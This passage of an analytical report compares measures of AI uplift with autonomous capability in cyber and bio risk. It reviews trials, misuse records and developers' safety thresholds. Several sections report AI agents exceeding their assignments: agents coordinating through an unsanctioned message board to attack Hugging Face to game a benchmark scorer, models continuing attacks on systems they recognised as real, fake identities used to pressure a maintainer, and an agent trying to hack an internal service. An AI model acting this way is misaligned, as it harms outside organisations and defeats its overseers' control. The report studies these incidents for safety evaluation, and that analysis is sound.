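People could also raise t above a. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help, such as a hint or a missing file. It then solved two more, and its new score of 5,700 would have won the competition.

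In one of those challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person with relevant experience told it to analyse the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested where to look next. The agent then did most of the work. This is strong evidence that brief expert help can get an agent past a particular obstacle, but weaker evidence of how large the gain is, because the developers chose challenges the agent had already failed and gave it a second attempt at each. A fair comparison would have given the agent the same extra time without help.

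### Teams that chose to use AI

Far more people took part in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online competition that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. People supervised the AI teams, so their results measure t, not a.

On average across the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Hack The Box found a smaller advantage when it compared higher-ranked AI teams with equally high-ranked human teams.

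| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates (AI to human-only) |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. No AI team solved three of the challenges.

The narrowing is consistent with skilled people having less to gain, but the gain in percentage points can rise even as the ratio falls. An increase from 10% to 32% among ordinary teams (a ratio of 3.2) is a gain of 22 points, while an increase from 50% to 84.5% among the best (a ratio of 1.69) is a gain of 34.5 points. The maximum possible ratio is also lower when people already do well. If the top human-only teams solved 59% of the challenges, a perfect AI team could not have exceeded a ratio of about 1.7.

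The headline ratio also depends on how Hack The Box averaged the results. It took the mean of the ratios for each challenge, which gives rarely solved challenges a lot of influence. If AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time against 20% for humans, and another 4% of the time against 0.5%, the two ratios are 2 and 8. Their mean is 5, although the AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

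The comparisons at the top involve few AI teams, since the top 5% of each group is six of the 120 AI teams and 48 human-only teams. There were also eight times as many human-only teams, so the best of them had more chance of being exceptional. The best human team's win shows that very skilled people could still beat supervised agents in late 2025, but it doesn't show that AI would have failed to help that team.

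The claims about speed are even less certain. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human-only teams.

The larger problem is that teams chose whether to enter with AI. Teams that build or operate agents may have more technical skill than the average human-only team, and many human-only teams may have entered casually. Of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved none. More skilled entrants could produce a high ratio even if the AI contributed little, so NeuroGrid can't give an estimate of uplift comparable to a randomised trial's.

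An earlier contest suggested a different gap between the top AI and human teams. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of 20 challenges in a Hack The Box competition in April 2025, yet the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. The tasks were evidently easier, since so many teams came close to a perfect score. A team's rank is therefore a poor measure of AI capability unless we also know how difficult the challenges were.

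### How general the shortfall is

People with AI did worse than AI alone on several of the biology benchmarks, and most human teams did worse than the best agents in the campus competition. A large medical trial found an even bigger shortfall. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

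When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. If a third of the people with AI succeeded, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did, which is an uplift from AI of about −13 percentage points.

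The models' advantage was smaller in judging how urgently to seek care. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while people with AI did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's results were not significantly different from those of people with AI.

Bean and colleagues found that a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so a good part of the models' help was lost before the user had any correct advice to follow. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

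The rest of the loss came after the models gave their advice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Shorter lists may account for part of this loss, because an answer counted as a success if it contained at least one relevant condition. If each suggestion independently had a 34% chance of being correct, a list of 2.21 suggestions would succeed about 60% of the time and a list of 1.33 about 42% of the time. The gap between t and a would then partly reflect list length as well as how well people used the advice.

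This trial also differs from an attack in ways that probably make the shortfall larger. Participants did two short exercises about imaginary illnesses and had little at stake. Unlike people attempting a hacking challenge, they had no way to check whether an answer was right. The models were older than those in the biology and hacking studies, and they could only produce text.

Doctors have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI did not improve radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, and another in which doctors with a language model only marginally outperformed doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than doctors with or without it. Professional knowledge evidently does not guarantee that someone will recognise when to follow an AI.

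Older research found a similar pattern across many tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

That average compares t with the higher of h and a, so t can still be above a. Where people were better than the AI, for example, a combination could do worse than the people alone and still beat the AI. The average is also consistent with uplift. People who score 20% alone and 50% with an AI that scores 60% alone have gained 30 points.

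The experiments are also a poor guide to current agents. The literature search ended before agents could complete long tasks reliably. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* also found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on results.

The shortfall is common enough that we should not infer a low a from a low t, but it does not always occur. Brief expert help improved the best agent in the campus competition, and novices with AI roughly matched the average model on the pathogen test.

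Much of the variation could depend on how much of the work has to pass through the person. In the medical trial, the AI had only the information the user gave it, and its advice affected the result only if the user followed it. In RAND's re-run, the agent could inspect the target and act on what it found. If this explanation is right, t should move closer to a as agents replace chatbots, even if users become no more skilled. None of these studies tests the explanation directly, because none varies the tools while keeping the model, tasks and people the same.

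### One model, one set of tasks and four groups

Studies often leave out one of the three groups needed for a complete comparison. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, for example, describes a test in which ten professional security testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in Stanford University's computer science network. Such a test can compare people alone with AI alone in an unusually realistic setting, but it cannot show what the professionals would have achieved with the agents.

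An experiment that settled the matter would use one model, one set of tasks and four groups:

| Group | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing (the person has internet access) |
| Person with chatbot | Give advice |
| Person with agent | Run commands, with the person free to steer or to hand over the task |
| Agent alone | Run the same commands, with nobody helping |

The researchers would randomly assign people to work alone, with the chatbot or with the agent. The uplift from advice is the success rate of people with the chatbot minus that of people alone. The uplift when delegation is possible is the success rate of people with the agent minus that of people alone. Subtracting the agent's success rate when it works alone from that of people with the agent shows what the person adds, which could be negative.

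These differences can be interpreted only if the conditions match closely. Every group needs the same task instructions, reference materials, time limit and scoring, a requirement the biology study did not meet. The groups that use AI also need the same fixed version of the model, the same safeguards and the same computing budget. If the agent alone gets three attempts at a challenge, a person with the agent should also get three.

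Participants should practise with the tools beforehand and earn more if they succeed. The researchers should also record what each person delegates. If people with the agent do worse than the agent alone, these records would show whether they refused to hand over the work, interrupted it, or rejected a correct result.

The human groups would account for most of the cost. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time alone and people raise that to 60%. A study comparing two groups of people would need nearly 400 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference. Agent runs are cheap enough to measure the agent's success rate alone, a, very precisely, and comparing one group of people with that rate would take only about 200 people. But the researchers would need many different tasks, because running an agent a thousand times on one challenge shows only how good it is at that challenge.

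For now, measuring t requires real people. Simulated users would be even cheaper, but when Bean and colleagues tried them, the simulated users scored better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones.

Repeating the experiment with an older model would separate the effect of better tools from the effect of better models, which RAND's two studies could not do. If novices did badly using the older model as a chatbot but well using it as an agent, earlier chatbot trials underestimated how much the AI of the time could help people. If they did badly both ways and succeeded only with the newer model, the earlier trials were accurate for the older model but are now out of date.

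## Records of real attacks and incidents

Records of real attacks show how attackers divide the work with an AI. Some come from logs that attackers left behind, and others come from AI developers, who can see much of what people do with their models. A few records also show AI systems breaking into real organisations when no attacker had asked them to. These records can't provide an uplift figure, because nobody assigns real attackers at random to work with or without AI.

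### Attackers who use AI for parts of the job

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

Most of these 832 people wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

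The score adds together how threatening the attacker is, how much the AI contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. More dangerous attackers could therefore raise it even if the AI helped each of them no more than before, so the rise doesn't measure uplift. Guru and colleagues also say that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one. That would be a big change within a year, but a smaller improvement could still explain a good part of the rise.

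Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, emphasises a shift towards the later stages of attacks. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The longer analysis describes the shift more cautiously, since the most common techniques barely changed over the year and later-stage use stayed rare. These numbers fit a slow drift better than a change in how attackers work.

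The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference. Anthropic infers that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. This is plausible, but the count doesn't measure how well the techniques worked. It also omits anything skilled attackers did without Claude, so the real gap in ability may be much wider. There is also no count of what the least skilled attackers would have managed without AI.

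Cisco Talos, a security research group outside the AI companies, studied prompt logs that attackers had exposed by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs included hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models to develop attacks and find exploitable software flaws.

An uplift trial is the natural test for this kind of misuse if participants get the tools attackers use. Of the accounts Anthropic analysed, 80% had misused Claude Code, which can run commands. RAND's trial offered only chatbots, so it measured a more limited form of help than most of these attackers were already using.

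### Attackers who hand the work over

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic reports that the group succeeded in a small number of cases.

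PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Anthropic estimated the AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, and that the figure met with scepticism. Even if the figure is right, it describes the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo on the case, explains that people chose the targets, reviewed the agent's findings and approved further actions. This supervision may have been essential, because the agent sometimes overstated its findings or made up data.

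The division of labour probably helped the group most by letting it attack more targets. If an operation takes the same total work as before and people do only 10–20% of it, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Trials that measure only success rates don't capture this increase in volume. The campaign is much weaker evidence that AI raised the chance of success per target, because a state-sponsored group could well have broken into some of these organisations anyway.

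Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They attribute the danger to how the attackers had the agent link many attack stages and make decisions between them.

Neither kind of test gave a clear warning at the time. RAND's trial, which began in the same month, found little detectable uplift from chatbots, and no model completed AISI's simulated corporate network until the following April. But the attackers needed a model that could do long stretches of work between decisions by a competent person, not one that could finish an attack alone. Testing for what they needed means pairing an agent with a skilled supervisor.

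The next case involved a much less skilled attacker. In June 2026, the research group OALABS described more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's similar tool, Codex, recovered from a server that one attacker had compromised. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker usually gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the details and carry them out. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

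The attacker's vague instructions alone are weak evidence that he lacked skill, because such instructions were also common in the campus hacking competition, where some competitors were experienced. His other mistakes are stronger evidence. He gave the agent personal details that helped researchers work out who he probably was, and he left his complete logs where the server's owner could download them.

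If the researchers are right about his ability, the breaches depended mostly on what the agent could do, and his uplift was probably large. The uplift can't be calculated, though, because nobody knows how many attempts the 14 breaches took or how many companies he would have breached without AI.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces one attacker's activity back to February 2026. Testing agents on realistic targets would have given the best warning of this activity, but Sperisen and colleagues ran such tests with models available in April. The attacker also used models at least one generation behind the frontier. A developer that tests only its newest model may therefore overlook what people can already do with its older ones.

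An autonomy test could have shown that such an attack was possible, but not how many people would attempt one. That number depends on how many have a motive, know about the tools and expect to get away with it. Safeguards could also deter some of them, although in this case the two agents issued only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

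OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

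The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR had better evidence of the motive because it could examine the agents' recorded reasoning, but there was so much material that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

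On either account, the harm was a by-product of trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some joined the attack even after recognising that it lay outside their assignment. The attack did not improve their scores. A useful propensity test would therefore have to measure what agents do when they are stuck, as well as whether they have hostile aims.

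No uplift trial could have warned of this attack, because there was no human attacker. Autonomy tests were more relevant, and the attack grew out of one that OpenAI was running. But an autonomy test that scores agents one at a time would have understated what these agents could do together. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

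The message board also undermines the usual way of bounding rare behaviour from clean test runs, because that method assumes the runs are independent. On Hugging Face, more than half of the agents that used the board later joined the attack. Tests of agents that could not find one another would have poorly predicted how these agents behaved as a group.

The warnings came from monitoring rather than test scores. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling an outage in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' communications. When the company later reviewed its training records, it also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

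### Breaches found by looking back

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, the first in April.

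In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into the third organisation.

Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Anthropic had wrongly told all three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Their task was a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target. The incidents differ from the Hugging Face attack because the evaluators had asked for an attack and the models mostly took the real targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

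That explanation works less well for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but convinced itself that it wasn't. Only the internal model, the newest of the three, stopped after deciding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into this, because the models faced different scenarios and two of them had only one run each.

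The attacks used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so an agent did not need a high score on an autonomy test to do real harm. A more informative test would let agents find evidence partway through a task that their target is real, and count how many stop. Evaluators can do this with systems that only appear to belong to outsiders, though a capable model may realise that the setup is staged.

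### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI found similar behaviour in July 2026, when it ran seven models on cybersecurity challenges with internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

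Such behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The comparison suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour in this setting, but does not show by how much.

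The instructions were part of the cause. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its assignment. But agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended. AISI later observed GPT-6 Astra carrying out unrequested attacks in simulations. Those simulations give better warning of this kind of behaviour than a capability score does.

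### When attacking is the assigned task

All three sets of incidents happened during cyber evaluations. The models were supposed to attack something, they ran without the usual safeguards, and some of their tasks were impossible or wrongly specified. Breaking into a network would rarely help an agent book travel or edit documents, so the attack rate in these tests is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

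Anthropic says that the protections on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But these safeguards offer less protection inside a company, where researchers often switch them off or use unreleased models.

In at least one earlier episode at OpenAI, the agent's task had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on files it could not reach. It tried to compromise an internal service to get them, and failed. We can't estimate from one training case how often this happens among customers, but the case shows that an impossible task can be enough to lead an agent to try hacking without being told to.

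More systematic records would help. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such a list could show which situations recur, even though it mixes behaviours as different as faking a result and attacking another company. METR wants companies to track these incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

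### Counting without a denominator

To estimate how often something happens, we need to know how many chances it had to happen, and records of attacks rarely include that number. The 832 banned accounts could belong to most of the people who used Claude for serious cyberattacks that year or to a tiny fraction of them. They are also a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because it had enough detail to analyse them.

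Rates are easier to calculate for incidents in evaluations, because developers know how many tests they ran. But the rates vary enormously. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while 10 in 122 is about one in 12. The models, tasks and level of internet access all differed, and many of Anthropic's runs may have offered no realistic opportunity to attack an outsider. Neither rate can be taken as the chance that an agent attacks somebody during a normal day's work.

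Cases also enter the record only if somebody detects and discloses them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems and announced it five days before OpenAI named its models as the source. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its breaches had not noticed anything. Those incidents might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched its old transcripts.

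A sudden increase in disclosures can result from more searching for incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's incident, which its own security monitoring caught that same week, makes coincidence less likely but doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

Detection can also distort the picture of who the attackers are. If a fifth of the attackers who use AI were novices, and novices were five times as likely as the rest to leave their logs exposed, novices would make up 56% of the attackers whose logs researchers recover. Skilled attackers who clean up after themselves, or who run downloaded models on their own computers, may hardly appear in the record.

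The companies involved are also the main sources. A developer has an interest in publicising attacks that it stopped and in presenting its own models' failures as exceptional. Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation and says that OpenAI withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what METR noted. But OpenAI decided what non-public information METR could publish, and METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

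These problems matter less when the question is only whether an attack is possible. One well-documented breach by an agent is enough to refute the claim that agents can't breach real companies. A lack of recorded cases can't prove that claim, because attacks may have gone unnoticed or nobody may have tried.

### The empty record in biology

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system setting out to develop a biological weapon on its own. This may be because current systems cannot do the laboratory work, or because hardly anyone has given a capable system the goal, the equipment and the time.

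There have probably been few attempts, so the absence of cases rules out little. If ten independent attempts had all failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would still be about 26%. Nobody knows whether there have been ten attempts, and a state or group that tried would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

Records of people using AI are also less informative in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacker's logs can show the request, the agent's work and the resulting breach in one place. Chat logs about a biological project would show the advice but usually not what happened in the laboratory, so a developer who found them might not know whether the advice had worked.

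Some cyber intrusions have also caused limited damage and given developers time to correct their tests and safeguards. In biology, an outbreak could be the first clear evidence that a test result was too low.

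## How developers' thresholds and risk reports use the two quantities

Most leading developers have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve such frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. A threshold's wording determines which kind of test could show that a model is still below it.

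### Help, action or both

OpenAI's thresholds cover both quantities by design, describing what an AI could "help someone do or might be able to do on its own". The table classifies three developers' main thresholds in biology, cybersecurity, AI research and misalignment. The thresholds come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

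| Developer and threshold | What the model would have to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | Help |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce experts in a well-resourced team | Mixed |
| Anthropic, misalignment | Be able to commit sabotage, given wide access and heavy reliance on it | AI alone |
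| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Mixed |
| OpenAI, biology High | Help novices create known threats | Help |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | Help an expert create a novel threat, or do the full synthesis cycle without people | Mixed |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them | Mixed |
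| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance | AI alone |
| OpenAI, self-improvement High | Assist every researcher as a good mid-career engineer would | Help |
| OpenAI, self-improvement Critical | Fully automate AI research | AI alone |
| DeepMind, weapons uplift | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Help |
| DeepMind, cyber uplift | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Help |
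| DeepMind, AI research | Greatly accelerate progress (one level), or automate research teams (another) | Mixed |
| DeepMind, misalignment | Reason and act stealthily enough to undermine human control | AI alone |

When a model can reach a threshold in either of two ways, evaluators have to rule out both. To show that a model is below OpenAI's Critical level in biology, they have to show that it can't help an expert create a novel threat and that it can't complete the synthesis cycle through connected equipment. Even a large trial with novices doesn't support either claim.

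Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusual in mixing the two quantities. It is met if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. People still do part of the work, but the AI is judged against what a specialist would contribute. Evaluators can get some evidence by comparing the model alone with specialists on the parts of the work where expertise is scarce. Under the 2025 wording, the threshold was whether the model could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, which suggests comparing whole teams with and without the AI. That comparison would be hard to run, so the new wording is easier to test. But a specialist also notices when a project is going wrong, and separate test questions could fail to measure that ability.

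The misalignment threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more permissions, and a capability test alone would not show this.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, separated the two quantities in cybersecurity. It had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks. The second version, in February 2025, kept the two levels separate and set the assistance level at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources an attack requires. Version 3.0 dropped both the separate autonomy level and the tenfold figure. An AI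 that automates attacks for a user still counts under the remaining cyber level, because cheap automation helps the user. The misalignment levels now cover an AI that attacks without being asked.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The existing levels were still in use that November, when OpenAI rated a new model for vetted security customers as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that in the 2025 version, self-replication and undermining safeguards are only research categories, which don't have thresholds like those in the table. A commentary published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but considered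 the proposed safeguards inadequate.

All three developers measure at least some forms of help from a baseline fixed in the past or free of AI. OpenAI compares help for novices with the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Such baselines avoid the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model looks only slightly more helpful than the last, but they also make trials harder to interpret. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so a control group with today's internet may do better than people could in 2021. The measured uplift would then be smaller than the uplift OpenAI's threshold refers to.

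### Why the verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5 differ

A model can be over a threshold for helping people cause harm and still be rated low-risk for harm it might do by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (relating to known chemical and biological weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (relating to novel ones). The card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

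The CB-1 verdict leads to safeguards, and Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological protections as two earlier models. Treating a model as capable of something is a decision about safeguards, not an estimate of uplift, so it is compatible with trials in which 2025 models gave novices little benefit.

Anthropic's CB-2 verdict for Opus 5.5 is based largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2. Opus 5.5's test results were only modestly different, and it did not improve on several of those weaknesses, which limit its ability to replace scarce experts.

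This is reasonable evidence if the weaknesses concern something that only a leading specialist could otherwise provide, but weaker if a competent team could make up for them. The team in the threshold has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, so it may catch errors that would defeat a novice. Testing the model with such a team would show whether the team can catch them.

Judging each model by its predecessor can also miss small gains that add up. If a model is 20% short of a threshold and each successor closes the gap by five points, the fourth successor reaches the threshold even though each model differs only modestly from the last. Anthropic reduces this risk by checking specific weaknesses as well as overall similarity. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint about an earlier model's card. He accepted that a model about as capable as Mythos should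 get the same verdicts, but objected that the autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, which left Anthropic relying on impressions. In February, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures also show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and results from external testing were consistent with this.

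The misalignment verdict depends on a different argument, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out in August. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent more limited misalignment from causing catastrophe. The argument therefore combines limits on capability with evidence about propensity and Anthropic's defences. Anthropic lists ways the argument could fail, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

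The Risk Report appeared before Opus 5.5, and its main argument concerns Mythos 5 and another model it calls Model 2. Extending its verdict to Opus 5.5 therefore requires evidence that the new model is no more dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far on an automated audit of behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also expanded its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions are valuable because agents had attacked Hugging Face while stuck on tasks. However, a model that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than elsewhere.

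None of the eight claims concerns weapons, so the low misalignment rating doesn't depend on the model's failure to reach CB-2. That failure would be weak support for the rating anyway, because an AI could sabotage its successors' training without knowing any biology. Both verdicts rest partly on evidence from earlier models and would be weaker if Opus 5.5 differed from those models in ways the tests missed.

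A developer can't use a good result on a general behavioural audit to show that a model is hard to misuse. Opus 5.5 was the best model yet on the general behavioural audit, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

### The premises of two inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases. An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents such an argument for cyberattacks.

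The template divides the overall claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each:

1. The developer identifies risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and gives evidence that success at them indicates real skill.
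3. It tests the AI on those tasks by automated runs, automated runs with human oversight, or uplift experiments with people.
4. It shows that the AI does not raise the attacker to the level of the next tier of skill.

The developer must also state the assumptions that connect these steps and the ways each could fail, which Goemans and colleagues call defeaters. For example, a model's failure on a set of tasks supports the larger claim only if the tasks and conditions resemble real attacks.

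Goemans and colleagues leave loss of control to a separate safety case. A case with the same structure for a misaligned system would need very different premises.

| Premise about | "It cannot materially help an attacker" | "It could not do serious harm if misaligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | The risk models include the easiest attacks for a person with the AI | They include routes open mainly to the AI, such as sabotaging its developer's research |
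| Tasks | Failure on the tasks predicts failure in real attacks | The tasks reproduce the AI's real access, permissions and number of copies |
| Elicitation | Testers get at least as much from the AI as attackers could | Testers find everything the AI could do for its own ends, even if it hides its ability |
| Level | Any help is less than a stated increase over the baseline | The AI's ability is below the level needed for serious harm, whatever people can do |
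| Attempts | The AI doesn't make attacks so cheap that they multiply | Success remains unlikely across all the chances that all copies have |
| Timing | The developer notices new kinds of attack after release and can respond | The claim is already true during training and internal use |

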